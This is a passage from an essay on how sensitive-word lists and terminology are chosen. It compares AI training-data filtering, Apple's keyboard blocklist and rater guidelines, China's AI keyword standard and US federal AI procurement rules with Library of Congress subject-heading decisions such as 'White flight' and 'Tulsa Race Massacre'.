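Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, preserved more harmless text by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After they filtered out medical tokens, their largest model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They estimate that matching the medical ability of a model trained on unfiltered data would take 30 times as much computing power with document filtering, and 7,000 times as much with token filtering.

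The evidence on removing offensive language is mixed. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing all toxic sentences, 3.4 percent of the total, from the training data of small models significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself must have contributed to the bias. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on text with the toxicity edited out were much less toxic and almost as good at other tasks.

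A model that has seen little offensive text may not handle it well later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained on more toxic text were more toxic at first but easier to correct afterwards, up to a point. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models complied with harmful requests after safety training and some further training on maths problems. A model trained only on the safest text complied somewhat more often than one trained on ordinary web text, at 43.8 percent of requests compared with 38.8 percent.

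O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing biology documents works because a model can learn precise facts about a virus only from a small number of documents. In their view, a model can learn to insult people or agree to harmful requests from many sources, because neither takes such specialised knowledge. If they are right, the benefits of removing biology documents are a poor argument for a blocklist of offensive words. Filtering images can also fail to prevent unsafe output. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image models still produced some unsafe pictures after their developers had removed all the unsafe training images, apparently by combining elements of safe ones.

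Maini and colleagues had more success when they added material. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages in an educational style, which reduced compliance with harmful requests to 33.6 percent. Adding examples of refusals and moral lessons reduced it to 20.0 percent. Rewriting keeps more information than deletion, but the developer then decides how to present a subject as well as whether to include it. One original page was the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that everyone is equal. The opening of the conversation omits Duluth and the year.

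## Who writes the lists that AI systems use now

A developer who needs a list of sensitive words can borrow one that other people wrote for another purpose, write one in-house, or follow a government's specification. The source of the list affects who decides whether a word is sensitive, what reasons they give, and whether outsiders can see the list or object to it.

### A list that began in a search box

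The blocklist used to filter C4 began as Shutterstock's filter for autocomplete suggestions. The company's image library holds billions of user-submitted keywords, some of them vulgar. The staff chose entries for the list by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and acknowledged that the answer is subjective and varies with culture and language.

That question is sensible for autocomplete, because a customer can still type a listed word and a bad entry only adds a few keystrokes. When the list was used to filter C4, a bad entry removed whole pages from the dataset. The people who added the words had not chosen them to filter a language model's training data.

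Almost anyone could add to Shutterstock's list. The company put it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invited readers to add words "as you see fit", or to use it "to spice up your next game of Scrabble". The files contain only the words, without reasons for including them. Other programmers found many uses for the list. A GitHub page names a polling tool that keeps offensive words out of surveys and a program that flags swearing in place names on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. By March 2025, programmers had made 673 copies of the files on GitHub, and 102 problems and suggestions from users were still unresolved.

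The list is unusually open because anyone can read it and ask for a change. But a correction to the original does not reach the copies. If the maintainers deleted an entry, C4 would still lack every page removed because of it. A copied word list has no equivalent of the links that update headings in library records. Developers who reuse the list have to deal with its faults themselves, as Gold and colleagues did with their looser rule.

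### Apple's instructions to its raters

A company that writes its own list can fit the list to its purpose, but can also keep it private. Apple pays a contractor, Transperfect, whose workers rate answers from Apple's AI models according to written guidelines. Politico reported in September 2025 that Apple had revised those guidelines that March.

The list of "sensitive" topics already included LGBTQ+ rights, gun control and disputed territories, according to 9to5Mac, a news site that summarised Politico's report. The revision reportedly added diversity policies, vaccines and elections, and specifically named Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan. It also removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". Raters were to pay closer attention to answers about Donald Trump's supporters and about Apple itself. The revised guidelines covered Trump in more detail, but Politico found no change in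 how the model should ultimately handle him as a topic.

Apple told Politico that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false", and Transperfect also denied a change in policy. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* sides with Apple but points out that neither company denied updating the guidelines. Apple said it regularly updates the topics, including sensitive ones, that it uses to evaluate its models. Transperfect said the guidelines can change up to 70 times a year.

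The report and the denials can both be true, since Apple may have changed the text while regarding its principles as the same. Outsiders would need the full text of both versions and the reasons for the edits to know what the changes did. Labeling vaccines "sensitive" could mean that raters should insist on accurate medical information, or that they should reward evasive answers. Apple could have deleted the section on systemic racism because it no longer wanted raters to consider the subject, or because another section covered it.

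Outsiders have seen Apple's guidelines mainly by accident. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) describes a document of about 170 pages that another news site received through an anonymous tip. That site published only a summary, but an earlier version of the document, from September 2024, was already on the web. Anyone who disagreed with an entry would first have to learn that it existed, and Apple might have changed it again by then.

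### The phrases an iPhone won't suggest

Apple also keeps a list that does almost the same job as Shutterstock's original. The iPhone keyboard suggests the next word and lets people type by sliding a finger across the letters. In September 2026 the researcher Derik Kauffman noticed that sliding worked badly for "white man" but not for "black man". *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026) recounts how Kauffman used AI coding tools to trace the problem to a list of phrases in the operating system.

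Kauffman's website, Swipeblocked, shows 4,513 English phrases that the iPhone keyboard never suggests, most of which cannot be entered by sliding. Many are slurs or refer to sex or drugs, but others are political, including "Tibetan independence", "Kashmir dispute", "NSA surveillance" and "illegal immigrant". There are similar lists for 27 other languages and scripts. *iPhone keyboard quietly refuses to suggest about 100,000 phrases, researcher finds* (2026) reports that the English list had about 1,700 phrases in 2020, and that Reuters tested a small sample of phrases on an iPhone and confirmed the behaviour.

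The list as a whole doesn't fit a political programme very well. It includes both "left wing conspiracy" and "right wing conspiracy", and both "homosexuality is a sin" and "support gays". "Dictator Trump" appears beside "dictator" followed by Benito, Francisco, Josef and several other first names, which looks like somebody filling in a pattern. The list includes "Taiwan is country" but not the grammatical "Taiwan is a country". The entry for "illegal immigrant" also covers "illegal immunization". My guess is that software generated or expanded many of the phrases and that nobody checked them all, though only Apple knows.

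Even a careless list can treat people unequally, as the different treatment of "white man" and "black man" shows. The harm to any one user is small, because users can always type a word letter by letter. But the list affects hundreds of millions of people, and Apple had never disclosed it. The company told Reuters that the keyboard avoids suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive, but did not explain the political entries. As of November 15, its support page offered no setting to turn the list off.

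### The principles that developers publish

Some developers publish general principles for contested topics, even if they don't publish the lists and training examples that put them into practice. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, told models to pursue no agenda of their own and to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions, to avoid volunteering political opinions, and to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible.

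Critics can hold the companies to what these documents say, which they can't do with Apple's raters' guidelines. But the documents leave most decisions about particular words open. For example, some readers regard "illegal immigrant" as a plain description and "undocumented immigrant" as a euphemism, while others find the first insulting and the second accurate. An instruction to use the neutral term doesn't settle which one to use. The model's choice depends on the examples it learned from, the people or models that graded its answers, and its own judgment.

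An outsider can find out which term a model prefers by asking it many questions, but not who made that choice or why. Both companies have asked for public input on how their models should behave, though they keep the final say over the text.

### China's keyword standard

China's government specifies the kinds of content that AI services must avoid, but leaves the choice of words to the companies. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025, covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provides an English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Government bodies and universities helped draft the standard, as did some of the companies it applies to, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

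The standard is best known for its library of 10,000 keywords, but that number is not in its main text. The main text contains the requirements. Two appendices, both marked "for reference", list the risks and describe methods for assessing a service. The difference is as follows:

| Subject | Requirements in the main text | Reference methods in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Filter all training data and check what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means | A library of at least 10,000 keywords covering 17 risks, updated at least weekly |
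| Refusals | Refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal or "unhealthy" content, and answer all others | At least 500 questions to refuse and at least 500 not to refuse, both updated at least monthly |
| Generated content | At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks | At least 2,000 test questions, of which testers use at least 1,000 |

The 17 risks that the keywords should cover fall into two groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting pornography and spreading false and harmful information. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age. Under the appendix, each risk in the first group should have at least 200 keywords and each in the second at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500, so a company has wide discretion over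 the other 7,500. The standard supplies no keywords, so an employee has to work out, for example, which words might lead to content that officials would consider harmful to the national image.

The bank of questions that a model should not refuse discourages companies from blocking anything doubtful. It covers China's political system, history, culture, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. Testers ask at least 300 of these questions, and the model should refuse no more than 5 percent, so a chatbot that declined to discuss Chinese history would fail. But the answers must also avoid the listed risks, which leaves no room for dissent, and a model could pass by giving the official account every time.

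The reference methods matter more than their label suggests. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but according to its introduction, the document supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion. A company seeking approval therefore has a strong reason to follow the methods. The 90 percent requirement in the main text also refers to the appendices for both the risks and the test. Keyword libraries also appear directly in one requirement, under which developers of models that run on a user's own device must check generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries" and update those libraries regularly when the device is online.

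It is less clear how closely companies comply. CSET (2025) doubts that all of them will follow such rules while rushing to release new models. The standard is therefore good evidence of what the government wants but weaker evidence of what Chinese chatbots do.

The public can read the standard, which appeared online about two months after the government issued it. CSET could not find the full text of two related standards, on training data and data labelling, eight months after they were finalized. The keywords are even harder to see, because no provision requires companies to publish them. Companies must accept complaints and set a time limit for responding, but they write their own rules for handling them. They must also tell users that repeatedly entering illegal or "unhealthy" information can lead to a suspension, so a user who tested words one by one to work out the list could lose access.

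### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has not given AI developers a keyword standard of this kind. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets rules for the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

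The US order and the Chinese standard both involve a government's view of acceptable answers, but they differ greatly in scope and force. The Chinese standard applies to services for the public and covers training data, users' inputs and the system's answers. The US order does not regulate what a company offers to the public, and a developer that doesn't want federal business can ignore it. The main penalty under the order is losing a contract, whereas a Chinese company may need official approval to offer its service at all. The order also lets a developer keep a slant if users can see it, and the Chinese standard has no such exception.

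The order is not politically neutral. It treats DEI as a dogma, while many supporters of diversity programmes would call them a way to treat people fairly. Its opening section also names "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts it objects to. A developer could reasonably wonder whether a model may explain research on these subjects only in words the administration would accept.

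The guidance that followed, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), was milder. It repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI". Russell Vought heads the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies. Its requirements are mostly for documents. At a minimum, agencies must request a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles.

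An agency that wants more information can ask which types of output the vendor's filters restrict and what standing instructions the model receives. It can also ask about any changes made to comply with another government's rules, such as the Chinese standard. Federal buyers may therefore learn more than the public about a company's sensitivity lists, but the memo does not require agencies to publish the answers.

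The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems too. It also doesn't require agencies to apply them to models under free, open-source licences. Contracts must allow an agency to end a purchase if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

Hickok (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem because the memo doesn't define an ideological judgment. One method the memo suggests is to test whether a model gives equally helpful answers to matched questions from the left and the right. This can reveal some kinds of bias, but someone has to choose the questions and decide what counts as equal treatment.

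Agencies have since put the memo into practice. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) set out mandatory procedures for the department in May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon told its purchasing officials on October 20, 2026 that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language they can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

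The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, published drafts of a contract clause and took two rounds of public comments. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the points in dispute (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data (the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

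The companies' objections to the vague earlier rule had some effect. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments are mostly gone. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses, including ones it sets later, and may suspend the model's use at any time.

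The GSA clause has had the most formal public consultation of the lists and rules described here. It remains policy until the agency withdraws it or replaces it with a formal regulation. The agency has promised another comment period before issuing a regulation, and companies and members of the public could then ask what counts as "ideological content" and who decides.

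## What counts as a good reason for choosing one term over another

Shutterstock's blocklist and Apple's keyboard list contain words but no reasons for including them. The Library of Congress does better when it rejects a proposed heading, because its policy division publishes an explanation. In their proposals and in these decisions, cataloguers cite the words used in published works, the words readers search with, the name a group uses for itself, the name used in laws and official documents, and neutrality. These grounds often support different terms.

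### What published works can show

Literary warrant is the rule that a heading needs support in published works. Ferris (2022), in *Evolution of a Subject Heading*, says that headings should reflect the topics in a collection and that their wording should follow current literature. MELA's *SACO Submissions* (2024), a guide for Middle East librarians, is strict on the first point and says a cataloguer must have an actual item whose record requires the heading.

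Sheet H 202 of the Library of Congress' *Subject Cataloging Manual* covers the evidence for a term's wording. In the 2007 manual, the Library already told cataloguers to follow the "terminology used in current literature". When the Library of Congress (2015) revised the sheet, it added examples of long-standing but unwritten practices. Citing only the book being catalogued is seldom enough, and the Library expects cataloguers to consult reference works that suit the subject, such as statutes for a legal topic or an encyclopedia of science for a scientific one.

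The Library of Congress' *Summary of Decisions, Editorial Meeting Number 2103* (2021) shows how its policy division uses authoritative sources to judge proposed terms. One cataloguer had proposed "Children of women slaves", apparently for the children of enslaved women and white owners or overseers. The phrase covers all children of enslaved women, and the only source for a narrower term was Wikipedia, so the division asked for more research in authoritative sources. Another cataloguer wanted to change "Khams Tibetan language" to "Kham Tibetan language", to match the heading "Kham language". The division refused because several authoritative sources used "Khams" and because the languages called Kham are different from Khams Tibetan. The division approved 321 proposals that month, or 92 percent.

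Literary warrant works well for the name of a Tibetan language, but less well when the literature is itself prejudiced. *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies* (Knowlton, 2005) recounts how the librarian Sanford Berman published a book attacking biased headings in 1971, and how some critics replied that the headings merely reflected biased books. The critics may have been right about the books, but if outsiders write most of the books about a people, counting those books shows what outsiders call that people.

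### Readers, groups and governments

In 1951 David Haykin, who ran subject cataloguing at the Library of Congress, wrote that a heading should be the one "which the reader will seek in the catalog". Search records are the most direct evidence of what readers seek. Cataloguers can also cite the terms that people familiar with a topic use, which the Library's training material calls user warrant, and document them with reviews, blog posts or social media threads.

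The difficulty is deciding which reader to serve. Marshall, a critic quoted by Knowlton, objected in 1977 that cataloguers had in mind a reader who was white, Christian, heterosexual, male, and American or Western European. Counting real searches replaces this imaginary reader with actual ones, but it still favors the largest group. Cross-references weaken the case for following the majority, because readers who type an old word can still find the books. Convenience is therefore a poor reason to keep a heading that insults people.

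Self-naming is the principle that a group should be called what it calls itself. Evidence of that name could come from statements by the group's organisations, surveys of its members and its own publications. Tignor, in *Critical Cataloging*, reproduces such an argument against the heading "Negroes". The argument was that Africans preferred "African", according to a Nigerian, Fafunwa, and that Black Americans increasingly derided "Negro" as white people's language. The Library of Congress switched to "Afro-Americans" and "Blacks" in 1975. Knowlton found that by 2003 it had adopted 88 of Berman's 225 suggestions almost exactly and another 54 in part.

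A group's preference for a name is a weaker reason to use it when members disagree, as African Americans did when Jesse Jackson campaigned against "black". It is also weaker when the term describes what people do or believe. Writers who deny the Holocaust would be unlikely to choose the heading "Holocaust denial literature", but a heading they liked would mislead everyone else. The dispute over "trans-exclusionary radical feminism" is partly about whether people have a right to name their own political position.

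Official usage is the easiest reason to document, since a cataloguer only has to cite a statute or a government list of place names. It suits legal subjects, where readers need the term that lawyers and courts use. But Gross argues in the American Historical Association article that the US government's perspective has dominated the Library of Congress Subject Headings, so the headings have reflected its laws and policies even when these oppressed people.

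An official name may also be one that hardly anybody uses. In 2026 President Trump ordered the Interior Department to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America" in the federal database of place names. The librarian behind the blog Everybody's Libraries does not plan to adopt the name in his online catalogue. He argues that few readers would search for it and that the order ignored the wishes of people who live around the lake. If the Library of Congress makes the change, the only possible reason he sees to follow it is that libraries can share records more easily when they use the same names.

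### Neutral and unbiased

In 2017, after a dispute with Congress over the heading "Illegal aliens", the Library added sheet H 204, on how to evaluate proposals, to its manual. The sheet says that headings should "employ neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology". The same section also tells evaluators to consider whether a heading reflects common usage and whether a change would help readers find material. *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither H 204 nor the rest of the manual defines "neutral".

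"Neutral" can mean inoffensive or not taking sides, while "unbiased" means free of prejudice. A judge who convicts a thief has taken a side but may still be unbiased.

To keep wording neutral, a US standard for controlled vocabularies recommends "developing nations" over "underdeveloped countries". This choice is easy because both phrases refer to the same countries and the first is less disparaging. The example is little help with a topic that is itself a criticism, such as police brutality, because a milder name may describe a different topic.

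### The headings the Library rejected

Bailund, Gross and two other librarians studied how the policy division has used neutrality. They reviewed its published decisions from July 2005 to December 2024, along with cataloguers' discussions, and looked for patterns in the reasons for rejecting headings. They did not count the rejections that cited neutrality or a similar ground, so the study shows which arguments the division made but not how often.

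The division has rejected some terms explicitly on grounds of neutrality. In 2008, nine years before H 204, it rejected "Water scarcity" in favour of "Water-supply", which requires no judgment about how much water there is. In other decisions it gave related reasons, objecting to "Negative campaigning" and "Zombie firms" as involving judgment, to "Dive bars" and "Banana republics" as pejorative, and to "Jim Crow laws" as expressing a viewpoint.

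In many other cases the division gave a different reason, and the researchers infer that neutrality was the underlying one. The division often declined to start a "pattern", a type of heading that cataloguers could then repeat for similar topics. It rejected "White fragility" in 2020, saying that no heading ascribed an emotion or personality trait to a race or ethnic group, although LCSH had included "Post-apartheid depression", for the feelings of white Afrikaners, since 2010. It also rejected "Food deserts" because "Food security" covered the topic, and "Genocide denial" because "Genocide" did.

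The main case is "White flight", the movement of white residents out of areas as Black residents move in. A group of cataloguers who work on African American headings proposed it as a heading in 2024, citing Kevin Kruse's book *White Flight*, about Atlanta, two encyclopedias and Wikipedia. The division rejected it, saying that LCSH had no pattern for combining migration with its social causes and that starting one, "particularly in this case", would conflict with neutrality. Other librarians pointed to two existing headings that seemed to combine them already: "Great Migration, ca. 1914-ca. 1970", about African Americans, and "Amenity migration". The Supreme Court and the Library itself have also used the phrase "white flight", so the proposal had support from published works, common usage and official usage. The division did not change its decision.

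The division can also change headings it accepts to make them more neutral. The proposal for "Blackface" placed it under "Racism in popular culture" and defined it as a caricature meant to insult people of African descent. The division moved it to "Impersonation" and removed the reference to insult. American Libraries describes a similar dispute over "Night Riders", a name for people who violently attacked African Americans. The Library wanted to include a more neutral sense of the term, which referred to tobacco farmers who resisted monopolies, but it reversed its changes when the proposers objected.

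Bailund and colleagues conclude that neutrality has kept headings about prejudice and marginalised people out of the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), or hidden their subjects under vaguer words. They want cataloguers to aim for equity instead, by weighing how a term could help or harm the people it describes and giving priority to sources from those communities. They attribute the decision on "White flight" to discomfort with a term that exposed white racism.

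Their examples are good evidence that the division has applied its rules inconsistently, but weaker evidence of its motives, because it turns down non-political headings for the same stated reasons. In March 2021 it rejected "Bronze figurines, Neolithic" because LCSH had never used "Neolithic" to qualify an art form, and "Semiconductor nanocrystal doping" because it was too specific. It also rejected a heading for dive bars, which doesn't concern a marginalised group. To show that the division is harsher on headings about prejudice, researchers would need to compare its rejection rates for otherwise similar proposals. Some refusals were also temporary. The division rejected "White privilege" in 2011 and 2016, then accepted "White privilege (Social structure)" in 2022.

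### The best case for neutrality

The decision to use "Water-supply" instead of "Water scarcity" is easier to defend than it looks. If two authors disagree about whether a region is short of water, readers can find both books under "Water-supply", and the cataloguer does not have to decide which author is right. Using a different heading for each book would separate the two sides of the argument. The drawback is that readers who want only books about shortages have to search through everything on water supply.

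Neutrality also limits how cataloguers can use power that readers never gave them. Under an equity rule, somebody has to decide which groups need protection and who speaks for them, and a later administration could use the same discretion to favour different groups. Bailund and colleagues answer that people can exploit neutrality too, by taking offence at a critical term and demanding its removal. They are right, but this is as much a reason to define neutrality narrowly as to abandon it.

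Reformers have themselves asked for neutral headings. Knowlton criticised LCSH for adopting one group's language "rather than seeking a more neutral set of terms". Berman wanted several changes of this kind, such as replacing "Race question" with "Race relations" and deleting "Yellow peril". Some people who care about inclusive language also don't want "White flight" used. Diversity Style Guide's *White flight* (2021) defines it and tells writers to avoid it, without giving a reason.

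Defenders of neutrality in libraries often mean something broader than neutral wording. James LaRue, a former head of the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, describes neutrality as not denying access to people whose thinking librarians dislike. A catalogue could meet that standard and still have a heading for white flight, since the heading would lead readers to books that defend the people who moved as well as books that condemn them.

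Neutrality is a good reason to choose the less judgmental of two terms for the same thing, but not to leave a subject without a heading when people write books about it and readers look for those books.

### From "riot" to "massacre" in Tulsa

On May 31 and June 1, 1921, a white mob attacked Greenwood, a mostly Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Some estimates put the death toll as high as 300, and more than 10,000 African Americans lost their homes. For many years people called this the Tulsa Race Riot, which was also the term used in the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH).

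In the summer and fall of 2020, librarians at the University of Oklahoma worked on a proposal to change the Library of Congress subject heading, according to their abstract on Stephen's Lighthouse. The Library accepted "Tulsa Race Massacre" the following year. The librarians had to show that "massacre" was both historically accurate and the predominant term, according to the university's statement, reproduced in *Library of Congress Accepts University of Oklahoma Libraries’ Proposal to Change Subject* (Price, 2021). Their evidence included the Library's own research guides, congressional documents and the number of Google searches for each name.

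Most of the grounds supported the change. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Library of Congress Changes Subject Heading of the Tulsa Race Riot* reports that most historians now consider "massacre" more accurate. The congressional documents showed official usage, and the Google figures showed what people searched for. The search figures are the weakest evidence, because news coverage can raise them and they cannot show what happened in 1921. The librarians also credited survivors, descendants and Tulsa's Black community with keeping the memory of the event alive. Older writing mostly used "riot", so it matters that H 202 refers to current literature.

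A cataloguer could have defended either name as neutral. "Riot" is the milder word, so a cataloguer who wanted to avoid offence might have kept it. But it was also the more prejudiced word, because it implied that African Americans had committed much of the violence. The Library gives reasons only for proposals it does not accept, so the public cannot tell which argument persuaded it.

### Concentration camps and internment camps

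Ferris, a cataloguer at the University of Colorado Boulder, visited Auschwitz and the camp at Drancy, near Paris, in 2018. The Nazis had gathered Jewish people at Drancy before sending them to Auschwitz. The catalogue listed Drancy as "Drancy (Concentration camp)", and "Internment camps" was only a cross-reference to "Concentration camps". Ferris thought these headings obscured the difference between a transit camp and an extermination camp.

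In February 2020 Ferris submitted two proposals, one to remove the cross-reference and the other to make "Internment camps" a separate, related heading. The evidence came from two books, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's website, an online article and Wikipedia.

In April 2021 the policy division replaced the heading "Concentration camps" with "Nazi concentration camps" and "Internment camps". Books about camps run by other governments now go under "Internment camps", although cataloguers may propose separate headings for particular regimes, such as the Khmer Rouge. Ferris was able to change the label to "Drancy (Internment camp)" that July.

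Scholars and the public use "concentration camps" differently. The historian Dan Stone, whose book Ferris cited, writes that the term has come to suggest places like Dachau, although most such camps were quite different. The division's choice follows popular usage. It helps readers who want books about Nazi camps, but it gives a milder name to camps that a historian might call concentration camps. It also makes "Nazi concentration camps" a subtopic of "Internment camps". "Nazi extermination camps" is a cross-reference to "Nazi concentration camps", so the catalogue still treats an extermination camp as a kind of internment camp.

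The reasons for choosing a term conflict more sharply over the camps where the United States held Japanese Americans during the Second World War. LCSH described these events as "Evacuation and relocation", which was close to the language of the government, whose War Relocation Authority ran the camps. Librarians proposed "Forced removal and incarceration", which Bailund and colleagues describe as the preferred usage, but in 2021 the Library of Congress chose "Forced removal and internment". Official usage also varied, since President Franklin Roosevelt had called the camps "concentration camps".

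The division rejected "Incarceration camps" as a heading in 2024, citing a preference for "non-loaded language", and the term is now only a cross-reference. But the division's definition of "Internment camps", which lvciszh's *Internment camps* displays, refers to people "who are incarcerated without charges by the government". If the word is accurate enough for the definition, the objection to using it in the heading must be about tone.

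### What these grounds would mean for an AI list

Because a filter can remove a page entirely, evidence that settles a heading may not justify a filter.

A word's frequency in published text shows how common it is, not whether a system should filter it. The other part of literary warrant, the rule that a heading needs an actual book, is more useful. Developers could similarly require every entry on a list to come with actual harmful documents that contain the word. They would also need a sample of harmless documents that contain it, to see what the entry would wrongly filter. An entry such as "Taiwan is country", from Apple's keyboard list, might not have passed this test.

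Users' searches and prompts can show whom a word filter would hinder. If most people who ask a chatbot about nipples are breastfeeding, a filter on the word will mainly hinder them. But how common a request is does not show whether it is harmful.

If a group uses a name for itself, that is a good reason for a chatbot to use the name in its answers and for developers to keep it off a blocklist. Developers cannot identify abusive sentences by checking whether they use a group's own name, because a threat against transgender people may use the word "transgender" correctly, and a history of racism may quote a slur.

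Official usage matters most when a law requires a company to remove or refuse something. The company can then cite the law as its reason, and users can check that law. But a legal duty is not evidence that the material harms readers. China's standard, for example, covers content that harms the national image, and a list of sensitive words based on it may protect the government from criticism.

Neutrality can help a developer word an answer, but it is a weak reason to remove a disputed topic, because the model then learns less about every side. A more direct test for bias is to swap one group's name for another, as with "white man" and "black man" on Apple's keyboard. The swap is harder when a term has no exact counterpart. Librarians thought "Great Migration" was a fair precedent for "White flight", but the policy division did not accept the comparison.

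## How a library changes a heading

A cataloguer with good reasons for a new term still has to persuade the Library of Congress to adopt it. The Library's ordinary procedure officially takes nine or ten weeks, and most of the steps leave a record that the public can read.

### From proposal to approved list

A proposal usually starts with a book or other item that the existing headings don't describe well. The cataloguer first searches LCSH to make sure no suitable heading exists. Ferris (2018), in *Birth of a Subject Heading*, recalls cataloguing a dissertation on libido and finding no heading for it. Fifteen years later the heading still didn't exist, so she proposed it in July 2015. Such gaps can last because a new heading depends on a cataloguer who needs it and takes the trouble to propose it.

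The cataloguer then researches which words books and reference works use for the topic. The proposal follows a set format that includes the heading, its cross-references, the sources and sometimes a note on what the heading covers. Cataloguers at the Library of Congress and its partner libraries enter proposals in an online system, and people without access to it can use a web form. Members of the public can also email suggestions.

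*SACO Proposal Workflow*, the Library of Congress's guide for partner libraries, gives this timetable:

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A specialist checks that the proposal follows the basic rules |
| 2–4 | Staff compile the tentative list and post it online |
| 5–6 | People comment, and a policy specialist examines every proposal |
| 7–8 | The policy division decides at an editorial meeting |
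| 9–10 | The Library posts the approved list and a summary of decisions |

The possible outcomes are approval, approval with changes, rejection, withdrawal and a request to resubmit. Staff do not tell proposers the outcome, so proposers have to look for it in the published lists. The division accepted one of the two proposals Ferris describes and rejected the other even after she had revised and resubmitted it.

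The timetable no longer quite matches practice. The Library of Congress's general description of the procedure allows about a month for comments, not two weeks. After June 2024, the Library cut its editorial meetings from monthly to quarterly. The lists still come out every month, so the division presumably settles many proposals outside the meetings.

### What the record keeps

Each heading has an authority record, the official entry that catalogues link to. In September 2024 the Library changed "Paralytics" to "People with paralysis". The record, as printed in the Library's *Approved Monthly List 06 LCSH (June 21, 2024)*, has these main parts:

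| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Heading | People with paralysis |
| Cross-references | Paralysis--Patients; Paralytics [Former heading]; Paralyzed people |
| Broader heading | People with disabilities |
| History note | Heading changed from Paralytics to People with paralysis in September 2024. |

A reader who types "Paralytics" can still find the books, and anyone can see when the name changed. The cataloguer's proposal cites sources for the new term, though the monthly list leaves them out. The Library could reverse the change by swapping the heading and the cross-reference.

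Some headings have changed several times. The heading for Baybayin, a writing system from the Philippines, used the word "script" until April 2022, then "alphabet", and has used "syllabary" since September 2024. Both earlier headings remain as cross-references.

This public history has gaps. The summaries of decisions, which go back to 2005, cover only proposals that the Library of Congress did not approve, so they don't explain the change from "Paralytics". The Library also makes what it calls "off-list changes", which do not need a proposal on any list. People outside the Library can't comment on those beforehand.

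### Why changes often take longer than ten weeks

People had until June 18, 2024 to comment on the Library's *Tentative Monthly List 06 LCSH (June 21, 2024)*, which included the new names for headings about paralysis. Under the official timetable, the approved list should have followed within about four weeks, but the changes date from September, at least ten weeks after comments closed.

Other lists have been late. The Library sent out its *Summary of Decisions, Editorial Meeting Number 03, March 17, 2023* on June 15, almost three months after the meeting. The list for December 2024 came out in March 2025, according to Wayne State University's *Statement on Potentially Harmful Language in the Library Catalog and Collections*.

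One cause of delay is a shortage of staff time. The policy division cited a heavy workload when it temporarily limited each monthly list to 200 proposals. Once a list is full, only proposals for books awaiting publication can be added, and the others wait for the next month. The division hoped that shorter lists would at least move faster.

Changing one heading tends to mean changing related ones. The Library revised "Hemiplegics", "Paraplegics" and "Quadriplegics" along with "Paralytics", since keeping the old style for some kinds of paralysis would have been odd. In *SACO program updates*, Berthoud (2024) announced a separate procedure, starting in January 2025, for projects with at least 20 related proposals.

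In Georgetown University Library's *Reparative Cataloging Work Modernizes HoyaSearch Language*, the librarian Jenny Lobb says that a subject "has to 'blow up' enough" before the Library of Congress acts. Some delay is sensible for a new topic, because writers may not have settled on a name, but it is harder to justify when people already know that a heading is insulting.

Even when the Library of Congress decides quickly, other libraries can take years to relabel their items. In 2021 the Library of Congress replaced 40 call numbers in which the letter N stood for "Negroes". Wayne State began its own relabelling project in September 2025, with more than 1,400 items to reclassify.

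### What Sanford Berman changed

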